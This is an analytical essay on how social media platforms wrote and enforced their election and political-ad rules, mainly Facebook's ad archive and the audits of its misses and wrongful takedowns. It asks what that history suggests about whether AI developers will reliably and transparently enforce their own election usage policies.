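# What social media election policies teach about enforcing AI usage policies

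## What is being compared, and what would count as reliable and transparent?

Social media companies and AI companies both set rules for how people may use their services in elections. The practice became common among social media platforms (services such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X that distribute what users post or advertise) after the 2016 US presidential election, when foreign actors bought ads to try to influence American voters. Facebook and Google responded in 2018 by limiting who could buy election ads (Matias, Hounsel and Feamster, *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, 2021). AI developers, which build and offer general-purpose models, set such rules later. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and found that nine, including OpenAI and Anthropic, explicitly prohibited political uses such as campaigning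 or lobbying.

People began comparing AI usage policies with social media election policies almost at once. On January 15, 2024, OpenAI (2024) published its plans for that year's elections. It barred people from building applications for political campaigning and lobbying until it knew more about how effective its tools might be for personalized persuasion. It also barred chatbots that pose as candidates or government bodies, and applications that discourage voting. In *OpenAI sets rules to combat election misinformation. It’s been tried before*, CNN's Fung pointed out that much bigger social media firms with massive teams devoted to enforcing their rules had often struggled to do so, and predicted that OpenAI would probably do no better. Fung added that without federal regulation, the public could only take the companies at their word.

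Fung's point about enforcement concerns reliability, and the point about taking companies at their word concerns transparency. Both terms, and the rule itself, need tighter definitions before anyone can test a forecast. Fung described the rule as a ban on politicians and campaigns using OpenAI's tools, whereas OpenAI's text forbade anyone from building campaign applications. An auditor would therefore count a different number of violations under Fung's version than under OpenAI's.

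### Two kinds of rule, both voluntary

A platform's election rules cover political ads, information about how to vote, and claims about results. They determine who may advertise, what advertisers must disclose, and which posts the platform will remove or label. Platforms define political ads differently, so their rules cover different ads. Harper (2024) notes in *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* that Meta counts some ads about sensitive social issues as political, while Google counts only ads about candidates, officeholders, elections and ballot measures. An ad about gun control that names no candidate could therefore count as political on Facebook but not on Google.

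Many ad rules begin with self-declaration, in which the advertiser marks its own ad as political. The platform then places the ad in an ad archive, a public, searchable store of political ads with their sponsor, spending and reach. The archive can therefore miss ads that advertisers don't declare. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020) found that during Brazil's 2018 elections, some advertisers ran ads with the disclaimer required by Brazilian election law but did not declare them to Facebook, so the ads never reached the archive.

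An AI developer's usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, tells users what they may not do with a model. It becomes legally binding when users accept the terms of service or the model's license, and the developer can limit or close the accounts of users who violate it. The policy also formally binds users of open-weight models, but anyone can download these models and run them outside the developer's control, so the developer has few ways to see what users do.

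Both kinds of rule are voluntary for the company that sets them. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act lets platforms host users' material largely without liability and doesn't tell them how to moderate it, so companies wrote their own rules. *Is Trust & Safety Dead or Just Evolving*, from Tech Policy Press, draws this history from the scholars Citron and Waldman. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) likewise traces the political ad policies of Google, Twitter and Facebook to a lack of up-to-date legislation. Some of those policies pushed advertisers to obey disclosure laws that already applied to them. Others, such as Facebook's 2018 rule on ads about "issues of national importance", went further than federal regulators had been willing to go.

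AI developers are in a similar position. The EU AI Act requires them to disclose their usage policies, and companies' voluntary commitments to the US government call for a public account of appropriate and inappropriate uses. But Klyman found that neither the Act nor the commitments oblige a developer to enforce its policy or to forbid any particular use. China's rules do both. A voluntary rule here means one that a company sets for itself and can change or drop without breaking a law. Users accept terms that carry penalties, while the company has no obligation to provide any particular level of enforcement.

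Klyman distinguishes usage policies, which govern what users do, from model behavior policies, which govern what the model itself does. For example, developers train models to be polite but don't forbid users to write rude messages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a behavior policy. The company presents its usage policies as a complement that covers how people should use ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface. A developer can build part of a usage policy into the model by training it to refuse certain requests, or by adding a classifier, which is software that sorts requests or outputs into permitted and suspect.

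The overlap is only partial. For example, OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page for the current rules, allows a user to get help with a speech that a person will deliver but not to generate campaign texts at scale. The same paragraph praising a candidate's tax plan could be used for either. The model usually cannot tell which, because it "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use", as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says. A researcher who sends a chatbot forbidden requests and counts the refusals is therefore testing one layer of enforcement. A test of single requests will mostly miss another layer, which consists of monitoring accounts and penalizing users.

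### Four tests of reliability

Suppose advertisers submit 100,000 ads to a platform and 1,000 of them break its rules. The platform blocks 600 of the violating ads and, by mistake, 990 of the 99,000 permitted ones. These decisions produce three different error figures.

| Measure | What it divides | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | violations not caught, by all violations | 400 of 1,000, or 40% |
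| False-positive rate | permitted items wrongly acted on, by all permitted items | 990 of 99,000, or 1% |
| Wrongful-flag share | permitted items wrongly acted on, by all enforcement actions | 990 of 1,590, or 62% |

Most people first ask how many violations get through. An expert quoted by SecurityWeek in January 2024 asked this about OpenAI's new safeguards: "Will there be items that slip through the cracks?" This is also the hardest question to answer, because the miss rate is a share of all violations, including those nobody at the company noticed, and someone has to look for those. Platforms often publish prevalence instead, an estimate of how much violating content remains on the service. Prevalence can be low even when the miss rate is high. If ten posts in 10,000 break a rule and the platform removes two, the remaining violations make up 0.08% of the original posts, but the platform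 has missed 80% of the violations.

Wrongful flags of permitted material need two measures because rule-breaking is usually rare. A small error rate across a very large pool of permitted items can produce more mistakes than correct catches, as in the table. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that about one in ten removals was a mistake, a wrongful-flag share of roughly 10%. It also reported that fewer than one in 1,000 pieces of content were removed in error, which is close to a false-positive rate because nearly everything people post is permitted. A company and its critics can therefore quote very different error figures that are both accurate. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put average precision, the share of actions that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of 2026, leaving wrongful-flag shares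 of about 9% and 8%. These averages cover many kinds of rule, so they don't show how well Meta enforces its election rules.

In 2018 people accused Facebook of such errors, saying it had blocked ads for community centers, news articles and veterans' pages under its new political ad rules. Matias and colleagues argue that enough of these mistakes weaken civic life. Because a miss rate leaves out these mistakes, it cannot rank two companies on its own. A platform could bring its miss rate to zero by blocking every ad. More generally, setting a classifier to flag more readily will catch more violations, but it will usually flag more permitted items too.

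Good averages can hide unequal treatment, so researchers also test whether a company treats similar cases alike. They do this with an audit, in which someone outside the company tests its enforcement. In the form that Matias and colleagues use, testers submit material that is as similar as possible except for the one characteristic under study, such as political leaning or the advertiser's location, and compare the decisions. Their volunteers posted 477 ads on Facebook and Google before the 2018 midterms. Facebook wrongly prohibited 4.2% of the test ads overall but 17.5% of those for government websites, and the researchers found no evidence of political bias in the mistakes. These results support an accusation of sloppy enforcement but not one of partisan enforcement, which would need different evidence. Unequal treatment can also start with staffing. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024)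 reviewed the reports that EU law requires and noted in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* that X had more than 2,000 content moderators whose primary language was English and at most two each for several other languages, among them Polish and Dutch.

All of these tests measure enforcement at one moment, so they don't show whether the rule survives pressure, for instance from politicians, advertisers or the company's own budget. A rule that gives way is rolled back, meaning that the company withdraws or narrows the rule, its enforcement, or the means to check it. A company can keep the text of a rule while losing the capacity to enforce it. Harris (2024), who worked on civic integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that those teams no longer existed. An audit can reveal such a change only if someone repeats it,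 and Matias and colleagues warn that companies can alter their systems so easily that auditors may never establish patterns that last.

### Three tests of transparency

Campaigners had worked out much of what to ask for before AI developers wrote election policies. Accountable Tech's *Design By Democracy Summary* called on platforms to set out their election policies in one place, issue regular transparency reports during election season, and give independent researchers direct access to data. Harper asked AI developers for much the same in July 2024. These requests correspond to three questions about any voluntary rule.

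One is whether the company publishes the rule and announces changes to it. Many AI developers post their current rules, which is the easier part, but a developer can do that without announcing changes. Klyman cites a press report that in January 2024, the month of its election announcement, OpenAI deleted a line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies. The report's headline described the deletion as quiet. Anyone who read only the new version would not have known about the deleted line.

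Another is whether the company reports how it enforces the rule. Companies do this in transparency reports, which they publish periodically. Bommasani and colleagues trace the practice to Google's disclosure of government requests in 2010 and to Etsy, which in 2015 became the first platform to report on how it enforced its own terms. What a report contains matters as much as whether it exists. After the 2024 US election, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had rejected over 250,000 requests for images of the candidates and President Biden in the month before the vote. This shows that a safeguard was running, but OpenAI didn't report how many such requests succeeded, so readers can't calculate the miss rate.

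The last question is whether outsiders can check the report. Bommasani and colleagues found that platforms rarely gave third parties enough access to validate what they disclosed, and that companies had wide discretion over what to measure and how. Meta's precision figures illustrate the problem even though the method is public. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples content it has acted on and has its reviewers label each item as violating or not, sometimes in pairs with a third person to break ties. The resulting figure measures how often these reviewers agree with the original enforcement decision under Meta's own reading of its rules. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to publish error rates, undergo audits and share data with researchers.

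Poor reliability can damage transparency. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* points out that when Facebook fails to recognize an undeclared political ad, the ad also disappears from the public archive. Outsiders who search the archive for missed ads will not find them, and their absence may make the archive look complete.

### The inference to be tested

Many others have made claims similar to Fung's prediction. Schneier on Security's *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media* holds that the unregulated evolution of social media has lessons that apply directly to AI companies. Klyman expects developers to have many of the same problems with enforcement that platforms have had. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), which scores developers on what they disclose, likens their shortcomings after a model's release to those of social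 media companies in the previous decade. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, is more cautious, calling the analogy imperfect but arguing that, for regulation, most of the differences are matters of degree. A 2026 Just Security article asserts that both AI and social media companies enforce their internal rules "when convenient".

Put as an argument, the shared idea is that similar firms with similar incentives and no outside compulsion will behave similarly. It needs at least these premises:

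1. Platforms did in fact enforce their election rules unreliably and let outsiders see too little.
2. AI developers have similar incentives. A published rule protects a company's reputation at little cost, while enforcing it costs money and can offend users or politicians.
3. Telling forbidden political uses of a model from permitted ones is about as hard as telling political ads and posts from other content.
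4. No law or other outside force makes AI developers enforce their rules or open their enforcement to checking.
5. AI developers have not learned enough from the platforms' experience to act differently.

The premises about incentives and compulsion concern how hard a company will try, while the premise about difficulty concerns how well it will succeed for a given effort. A developer might put in no more effort than Facebook did and still miss fewer violations because its task is easier, or work harder and miss more because its task is harder. Even if the argument is sound, specific numbers would not carry over, since a miss rate for undeclared ads on Facebook is not an estimate of the miss rate for campaign messages written with ChatGPT. At least on its face, the inference is stronger for Meta and Google, which both run platforms and develop AI models.

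## What election rules did social media platforms adopt, and how were they supposed to work?

From mid-2015 to August 2017, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that ran fake American accounts, bought more than 3,000 ads on Facebook and Instagram for about $100,000. Stretch (2017), Facebook's general counsel, gave these figures in *Hearing Before the United States Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*. He estimated that 11.4 million people in the United States saw at least one of the ads and that perhaps 126 million received a post from one of the agency's pages. He also pointed out that the posts made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their feeds, and that 56% of the ad views came after the election. The figures don't show whether the ads changed any votes. But the agency paid for some of the ads in Russian currency, and Facebook began to investigate only after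 journalists and members of Congress raised the possibility that a foreign organization had bought ads.

Facebook had no rule at the time requiring buyers of political ads to disclose who was paying. It removed the Russian ads because they all came from inauthentic accounts, as *Improving Enforcement and Transparency of Ads on Facebook* (Kaplan, 2017) explained. *Statement by Facebook's Head of Security on Russian Election Interference* (infoDOCKET, 2017) reported that the vast majority of the ads didn't mention the election, voting or a candidate. They dealt with race, immigration, gun rights and similar subjects, so a disclosure rule for ads that name candidates would have missed most of the operation that prompted it.

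### A bill that failed and the rules that replaced it

On October 19, 2017, Senators Klobuchar, Warner and McCain introduced the Honest Ads Act. Federal law already required disclosure for some political ads on broadcast, cable and satellite, and the bill would have extended this to paid ads online. According to Senator Mark Warner's *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, any platform with at least 50 million monthly visitors would have to keep a public file on every advertiser that sought to buy more than $500 of political ads in a year. The file would hold a copy of each ad, a description of the audience it targeted, the average rate charged, the candidate or legislative issue concerned and the buyer's contact details. Platforms would have to keep the records for four years and make reasonable efforts to keep foreign buyers out. The sponsors argued in Senator Mark Warner's *Warner,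 Klobuchar, McCain Introduce Legislation to Improve National Security* (2017) that online ads should follow the same rules as ads on television and radio.

Eight days later, Facebook published its own plan in *Update on Our Advertising Transparency and Authenticity Efforts* (Goldman, 2017). The company promised a searchable archive of federal election ads, which would also cover four years and would show the amount spent on each ad and the age, gender and location of the people it reached. The following week, Stretch told the Senate that Facebook welcomed a conversation about legislation but that "we aren't waiting" for it.

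The timing fits a company trying to make a law unnecessary, and some reporting supports that reading. *Facebook’s Quiet Battle to Kill the First Transparency Law* (Timmons and Kozlowska, 2018) cites transparency campaigners and congressional staff who said Facebook was working against the bill while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, welcomed regulation in public. Two weeks after that report, shortly before testifying to Congress, Zuckerberg endorsed the bill, according to PBS's *Facebook 'moving ahead' with ad regulation before scheduled Congressional testimony this week* (2018). But he had announced first steps in September 2017, before the senators introduced the bill, so embarrassment over the Russian ads may have been reason enough. The bill got no further than a subcommittee hearing in June 2018, and LegiScan's *Honest Ads Act* (2017) lists it as having died in the Senate.

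Facebook's voluntary rules were broader than the bill in some ways. They covered social issues as well as legislation, had no $500 threshold, and kept ads for seven years. They were weaker in other ways. The bill would have required platforms to describe the audience an advertiser targeted, whereas Facebook's archive showed who saw the ad, which reveals less about the advertiser's strategy. Facebook also faced no legal penalty if its archive was incomplete. In November 2018, Warner and Klobuchar were still pressing Zuckerberg to close loopholes, in a release posted by Just Security (2018) that again argued for their bill.

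In October 2018, Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising trade bodies made a joint pledge by signing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation. Microsoft and TikTok joined later. Signatories promised to cut off advertising revenue to sites that spread disinformation, disclose political ads, act against fake accounts and bots, help users find reliable sources, and support researchers. Each company picked the commitments relevant to its service and reported on its own progress. For issue ads, the Code asked only for reasonable efforts to work out how to disclose them. The European Commission said it might propose regulation if the results were disappointing, so the signatories faced the threat of a law, as Facebook did in Washington. A group of media organizations, consumer bodies and academics that the Commission had convened to comment on the draft objected that it contained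 no measurable objectives, so nobody could establish whether a company had broken it.

### How an ad was supposed to reach the archive

Facebook's process is the best documented of any platform's. It first covered only election ads. In April 2018, Facebook extended it to "issue ads" (Goldman and Himel, *Making Ads and Pages More Transparent*, 2018), and the full system started in the United States on May 24.

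An advertiser first had to confirm its identity and location. VICE News (2018), which went through the process, had to supply an image of a valid driver's license and the last four digits of a Social Security number. This would have made it harder for an office in St. Petersburg to buy ads. But the check established only that someone with American identity documents was operating the page, not who was paying for the ads, so a foreign buyer could get around it with the help of one willing American.

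Next, advertisers had to indicate that an ad had political content and provide the name of its funding source, according to the instructions for developers in Facebook's *Marketing API, Ads with Political Content* (2018). The system therefore relied on advertisers' own declarations for both of the facts it existed to reveal. Even an honest advertiser could get the first one wrong, because it had to judge whether its ad met Facebook's definition.

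Facebook printed the name of the funder above the ad, after the words "Paid for by". In October 2018 VICE News tested Facebook's checks on these names by applying to run ads labeled as paid for by each of the 100 sitting senators, from pages for invented groups such as "Ninja Turtles PAC". Facebook approved all 100, though it rejected a label in the name of Mark Zuckerberg. VICE News never bought the ads, so the test covers only the approval of labels, not the later review of an ad's content. Facebook conceded that it should not have approved any of the 100, but defended the feature as part of a larger effort, since the archive would let watchdogs and regulators hold advertisers to account later.

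The company tightened this step a year later. Harbath and Schiff (2019), in *Updates to Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics in the US*, acknowledged that advertisers had tried to use misleading labels and announced five ways for them to support the name on a label. Three relied on government records: a tax number, a .gov or .mil address, or a Federal Election Commission number. An advertiser who used one of these got the words "Confirmed Organization" in the ad's information panel. The other two were for small businesses and local politicians, who could either give an organization's name, address, phone number and website, or name no organization and have the label carry the legal name of the person running the page. Even the strictest option confirmed only that an organization existed, so if a group with a bland name and anonymous donors bought an ad, the label showed only the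 group's name.

The ad then went into the archive. *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content* (Leathern, 2018) announced the archive on the day the full system started.

To catch political ads that advertisers didn't declare, Facebook planned to use classifiers and human reviewers, including more than 1,000 additional people on its ad review teams. According to Le Pochat and colleagues, software checked each undeclared ad before it ran and passed some to human reviewers. If either identified the ad as political, Facebook rejected it and left no public record of the attempt. If the ad got through, software or a user's report could still flag it while it was running. Facebook then took it down and put it in the archive with a note that it had run without a disclaimer. Le Pochat and colleagues point out that the public would never learn who had paid for the ad, since the advertiser had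 never named a funder.

This part of the system didn't rely on advertisers being honest, but it gave dishonest ones little reason to declare their ads. An advertiser who declared an ad had to show identification, name a funder and let the ad be stored publicly for seven years. An advertiser who didn't declare it avoided all three requirements unless Facebook noticed. Under the rules Leathern announced, an advertiser caught this way could not run political ads until it completed the authorization process, which it should have done already. Facebook could also restrict or disable a page that broke the rules. Goldman and Himel admitted at the outset that the company wouldn't catch every ad. The design therefore worked best on advertisers who had nothing to hide, and its effect on the others depended on how well the classifier detected their ads.

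### Three answers in 2019

By the autumn of 2019, the debate over political ads had shifted from who paid for them to what they claimed and how narrowly campaigns could target them. Facebook, Twitter and Google took different positions within about two months.

Facebook, the first platform to act, paid outside fact-checking organizations to rate posts and ads. It showed users less of the content rated false and refused to run it as advertising. In September 2019 it confirmed that fact-checkers would not review politicians' own statements. Advertising Law Updates' *Twitter Says No To Political Ads* notes that the exemption covered candidates' ads. But if a politician shared a link or video that fact-checkers had already debunked, Facebook would still act on it. Zuckerberg's reason for the exemption, in a remark carried by Graphic Online (2019), was that in a democracy it isn't "right for private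 companies to censor politicians or the news". Facebook also kept detailed targeting for political ads, arguing that campaigns and non-profits needed it to reach their audiences.

The obvious objection was that Facebook would now take money to spread a candidate's lies. Elizabeth Warren, then running for president, made the point in October with an ad that falsely claimed that Zuckerberg had endorsed Donald Trump, then admitted the claim was false. The exemption also required Facebook to decide who was really a politician, even though it had wanted to avoid judging what politicians said. When a San Francisco activist named Adriel Hampton registered to run for governor of California in order to buy false ads, Facebook sensibly decided that someone who had become a candidate to get around its policy didn't qualify.

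Twitter announced on October 30 that it would stop selling political ads. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, explained why in a thread that Democracy in Action's *Twitter to Stop Political Advertising* (2019) reproduces. Dorsey argued that a political message should earn its reach through people choosing to follow an account or share a post, and that paying for reach removes that choice. He also thought that Twitter couldn't credibly fight misleading information while selling targeted access to anyone who wanted to spread it. Like Facebook's exemption, the ban meant that the company didn't have to judge whether political ads were true, but Twitter also gave up the revenue from them.

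Dorsey anticipated the objection that a ban on political ads favors incumbents, who already have an audience, and replied that many social movements had grown very large without any. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since the success of those movements doesn't show how an unknown challenger for a local office would fare. *Elections integrity best practices* (2023), an Integrity Institute guide written by people who had worked on these problems at the platforms, warns that avoiding politics means defining it, which "is itself a political act", and that the line often favors incumbents wherever a company draws it.

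Google took a middle course on November 20, continuing to sell election ads but barring advertisers from targeting them by voter records or political leanings. Campaigns could still choose an audience by age, gender and postal code, or place ads next to content on a particular subject. Google said it wanted to raise voters' confidence in political advertising, reasoning that claims shown to a broad audience get more public scrutiny. It also said that its existing ban on false claims applied to politicians, although it expected to act on very few political ads. Strategists in both parties objected that the limits would hurt campaigns with small budgets, which would have to pay to reach many people who had no interest in them. Google's current policy, *Political content*, still restricts the targeting of election ads in some regions.

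I think the disagreement is easier to follow once one sees that the companies were restricting different things.

Twitter restricted who could pay to reach more people, Google restricted whom advertisers could target, and Facebook restricted neither but required disclosure. All three rules depended on a definition of a political ad.

### Is an oil company's ad political?

Warren raised this problem before Twitter had published its definition. Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren, Twitter CEO Jack Dorsey spar over political ad ban* reported her argument that fossil fuel companies could keep buying ads to defend themselves while groups fighting climate change could not buy ads to hold them accountable. BuzzFeed News' *Here’s The Major Exception To Twitter’s Political Ad Ban* reported Dorsey's reply that the rules weren't final and that Twitter was taking the concern into account.

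Twitter published its final rules on November 15. They banned ads that mention a candidate, party, government official, election, ballot measure, "legislation, regulation, directive, or judicial outcome" (Advertising Law Updates, *Twitter Releases New Global Political Advertising Policy*, 2019). Candidates, parties and officials couldn't buy any ads. Ads about causes such as climate change or gun control were still allowed, but advertisers couldn't target them by ZIP code or at categories such as "conservative" (MPR News, *Twitter details political ads ban, issue ads allowed*, 2019). Twitter's general counsel said cause ads can help public conversation but shouldn't drive political or legislative outcomes (Los Angeles Times, 2019). In Twitter's example, a group could pay to raise awareness of gun violence but not to call for a ban on assault weapons (The Japan Times, 2019).

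Facebook defined political ads more broadly than Google, whose definition covered only candidates and left out social issues. Facebook's definition covered any ad by or about a candidate, political figure or party, any ad about an election, and any ad that sought to influence public opinion on a listed social issue, such as environmental politics. Meta's current policy, *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, keeps the same basic categories.

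Suppose an energy company buys four ads. The two about drilling and solar panels are based on sample ads in Facebook's guidance, which InfluenceMap's *Climate Change and Digital Advertising* (2021) reproduces. The other two are invented.

| The ad's message | Candidate-only definition | Facebook's issue category | Twitter's 2019 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote out Senator Smith, who wants to ban drilling | Political | Political | Banned |
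| Tell Congress to reject the carbon tax | Not political | Political | Banned |
| Offshore drilling brings well-paid jobs to local communities | Not political | Political | Allowed |
| Our smart solar panels can lower your energy bills | Not political | Not political | Allowed |

The carbon tax ad is meant to influence a law, but under the candidate-only definition it would need no identity check, label or archive entry, and Google's targeting limits wouldn't apply to it. In Facebook's archive, which included issue ads, InfluenceMap found 25,147 ads from 25 oil and gas organizations for 2020, with more than 431 million views and about $9.6 million in spending. InfluenceMap could not do the same for Google, which published no such data on issue ads.

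A broad definition catches more of the ads that matter, but a narrow one is easier to apply, which makes mistakes less likely. A reviewer can usually see whether an ad names a candidate, whereas deciding whether it seeks to influence opinion on a social issue takes judgment. Harbath and Schiff had to explain, for instance, that an ad encouraging people to recycle didn't need authorization but one supporting a recycling law did. InfluenceMap found that Facebook treated similar ads from different oil companies inconsistently.

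Twitter's rule partly answered Warren, because it stopped oil companies from running ads against a climate law as well as environmental groups from running ads for one. But the rule was harder on groups that exist to change the law, because they can't easily do their work without mentioning legislation, while a company can improve its reputation without doing so. Grist observed that Exxon could still advertise its research on algae biofuel, while a politician couldn't run an ad promising action against oil companies. Mooney, in *Twitter to Hit Muffle on Advocacy Ads and 501(c)(4)s*, objected on behalf of advocacy groups that the ban shut out many environmental, public health and civil rights organizations.

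### Rules for ordinary posts

Posts were a different problem because nobody declares a post political before publishing it. Platforms had to find rule-breaking posts themselves or wait for users to report them, and there was far more material to cover.

The platforms agreed most readily on rules against false information about how to vote. In 2018 Facebook banned false claims about voting methods, such as that people could vote by text message, and in 2019 Harbath and Schiff promised to extend the ban to ads that discourage voting. The Integrity Institute describes bans on such misinformation as widespread. These rules are attractive partly because election officials can usually determine what is true, though not always in time. The Institute gives the example of rumors about closed polling places, which may concern a single neighborhood and matter for only a few hours.

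Claims about fraud or who had won were harder to handle, because the facts could remain in dispute for weeks. In 2020 Facebook and Twitter relied mainly on labels, which left the post up and added a warning or a link to reliable information. When a candidate declared victory early, for example, Facebook attached a notice that counting was still under way. Twitter also hid some posts behind a warning and limited how users could share them. Labels let the companies respond without removing political speech. But critics objected that a labeled falsehood could still spread, and supporters of President Trump saw the labels as interference.

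Facebook also stopped accepting new political ads in the final week before the vote, reasoning that opponents wouldn't have time to answer new claims, though ads already running could continue. After the polls closed, it stopped all ads about social issues, elections or politics in the United States, and Google paused election ads too. These pauses relied on the same system of declaration and detection as the archive, so an advertiser that hadn't declared its ads could keep running them unless a classifier or reviewer detected them.

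YouTube waited longest to act on claims of fraud. Until December 2020 it generally left up videos alleging that fraud had decided the presidential election, but added a panel with information about the results. On December 9 it announced that it would remove any newly uploaded video claiming that widespread fraud or errors had changed the outcome. Its reason for acting then was that the deadline for states to resolve disputes over their results had passed the day before, and enough states had certified their results to settle who had won. YouTube made exceptions for news coverage and commentary with sufficient context. Critics objected that the claims had already circulated for five weeks. *Political Advertising on Social Media in the 2024 U.S. Election* (Kurek, Harper and colleagues, 2024) reports that YouTube later dropped this rule for videos but kept it for ads.

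## How accurately did platforms enforce their election rules?

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from ads. Researchers can schedule a test ad for a later date, see whether the platform approves it and then withdraw it, which they can't do with a post. Facebook also lets anyone see every ad a page is currently running, political or not, so researchers can search for political ads that Facebook missed. Ads should be easier for a platform to judge than posts. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at New York University who co-led the largest audit, pointed out in Protocol's *How political advertisers get away with skirting Facebook’s rules* (2021) that Facebook knows who pays for an ad and has a profit motive to judge it correctly.

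### Political ads that nobody declared

Le Pochat and colleagues collected Facebook ads from July 2020 to February 2021, a period that included the US presidential election and municipal elections in Brazil. Their software was designed to make a daily copy of the active ads from every page that had recently run a political ad. It checked each ad again 14 days after first finding it, so the researchers could tell whether Facebook had acted. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages, and advertisers or Facebook had marked 4.2 million of these as political.

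Facebook required candidates, parties and similar advertisers to declare every ad they ran, whatever it was about. The researchers could therefore look for ads that Facebook missed without judging whether each one was political. They identified these advertisers' pages from election registers, published lists and the categories that pages chose for themselves, and counted every undeclared ad from those pages as a violation. The pages ran 122,973 undeclared ads, of which Facebook caught 6,010 and missed 116,963.

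Those missed ads produce very different error rates, depending on what one divides them by.

| Missed ads as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| undeclared ads from clearly political pages | 95% |
| undeclared political ads from any page that Facebook or the researchers identified | 78% |
| all ads from clearly political pages, declared ones included | 4.5% |

Meta cited a figure like the last one in its reply. Michigan Public's *Researchers explain why they believe Facebook mishandles political ads* (2021) quotes a spokesperson who said the findings suggested "potential issues with less than 5 percent of all political ads" and that Facebook offered more transparency than television or radio. The arithmetic is fair, but the figure is low mainly because advertisers declared more than four million ads themselves. It shows that the ad archive was fairly complete, whereas the 95% and 78% figures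 measure how well Facebook did when advertisers didn't cooperate. Edelson told Protocol that "Facebook isn't a very good cop" and that it was fortunate most political advertisers complied voluntarily.

The researchers' most quoted figure is that Facebook made the wrong decision on 83% of the undeclared ads that either Facebook or the researchers considered political. The figure excludes the millions of ordinary ads that Facebook correctly left alone, so it isn't the error rate for all undeclared ads.

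A larger gap in the evidence is that ads Facebook stopped before they ran leave no public trace. Facebook said that it rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States between March 1 and Election Day in 2020 because the advertisers hadn't completed its authorization process. If a tenth of these were distinct political ads, they would outnumber the 10,940 ads that the team found Facebook had missed on US political pages by 30 to one. Nobody outside the company knows the real proportion, because advertisers can resubmit an ad until it passes and some of the rejected ads may not have been political. The 78% miss rate therefore covers only ads that had already passed the first review, and the rate for the whole process could be much lower.

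During the pause on political ads after the 2020 US election, advertisers could not run an ad if they declared it as political. Le Pochat and colleagues found 1,018 pages that had run only declared political ads before the election and then ran 71,426 undeclared ads after it. The researchers inferred from the pages' history that these ads were very likely political. If most of them were, the figure of 10,940 missed US ads is a serious undercount, because it covers only pages the team could classify as political actors. The advertisers that ran undeclared ads after the election included a US senator and former presidential primary candidate who had spent almost $10 million on ads.

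Advertisers also faced few consequences when they were caught. All of the 75 pages with the most detected violations kept running ads afterward. Only 22 began declaring a larger share of their ads, and for 12 of those the improvement didn't last.

An earlier study in Brazil, *Facebook Ads Monitor*, used a different method to find undeclared political ads. Márcio Silva and colleagues had more than 2,000 volunteers install a browser extension that copied the ads in their Facebook feeds, and 715 used it actively. The team collected 38,110 distinct ads in Portuguese from the 2018 election period. Its classifier, set to flag only ads it scored as very likely political, flagged 835, or about 2%. The researchers checked 300 of these by hand and found 19 that weren't political and two they couldn't decide on.

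The 2% is the share of undeclared ads that were political, because the extension didn't collect ads that carried Facebook's electoral label. It doesn't measure what share of political ads went undeclared, so it isn't the false negative rate that Le Pochat and colleagues cite it as (they give 2.2%). The volunteers also weren't a random sample of Brazilians, since many heard of the project through the news. Still, the study establishes that undeclared political ads were easy to find. Facebook could have found 90 of them just by searching for the disclaimer that Brazilian law required.

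### Ads that Facebook took down by mistake

Facebook also took down many ads that weren't political. Three of the researchers on the 2020–21 audit reviewed a random sample of 300 US ads that Facebook had removed for being undeclared political ads. They judged that 166 (55%) didn't meet Facebook's own definition of a political ad, agreed that 65 were political, and couldn't agree on the other 69. The 55% is a cautious estimate of the share wrongly flagged, because it counts every disputed ad as a correct removal. Ads for commercial products and services were the largest group of mistakes, followed by ads related to COVID-19. Protocol's examples include a recipe for "silky peanut butter pie" and a listing for a Ford pickup truck.

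Facebook's own reversals give no hint of a problem this large. It restored only about 1% of the ads it had removed worldwide.

When few ads are political, a classifier can judge 99% of non-political ads correctly and still be wrong in 55% of its flags. Suppose advertisers submit 1,000,000 undeclared ads, of which 20,000 are political. A classifier that catches 40% of the political ads and wrongly flags 1% of the other 980,000 makes 8,000 correct flags and 9,800 wrong ones, so 55% of its 17,800 flags are wrong. It also misses 12,000 political ads.

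The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how rare political ads are. If 200,000 of the million ads were political, the same classifier would catch 80,000 and wrongly flag 8,000, so only 9% of its flags would be wrong. A platform's enforcement could therefore look more accurate during a campaign than in a quiet year, even if its software stayed the same.

Political ads were even rarer in the real data than in the example. Le Pochat and colleagues estimate that Facebook wrongly took down 40,191 ads worldwide, about 0.14% of the 29.6 million non-political ads they collected. The high share of flags that were wrong is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the technology was poor.

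The missed ads are stronger evidence. Facebook could have caught all 116,963 by reviewing every undeclared ad from plainly political pages, many of which had described themselves as political in their Facebook profiles. This would have required no fine judgment about what an ad meant. Edelson told Michigan Public that "the errors here aren't subtle" and attributed them to a lack of investment. She also blamed the wrongful removals on a "rudimentary" reliance on keywords, saying Facebook flagged ads because they mentioned vaccines or showed someone in a mask. The sample only partly supports her keyword explanation. The team traced just six of the 166 mistakes to a probable false keyword match, such as a shop called "Mayors", and thought Facebook's vague definition of a social issue explained more of them.

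Some of the ads were hard to judge. Three specialists who had time to discuss each ad still disagreed about 23% of the removed ones, often because they couldn't tell whether an ad sought to influence public opinion. One of these ads was a real estate listing that happened to show a candidate's yard sign.

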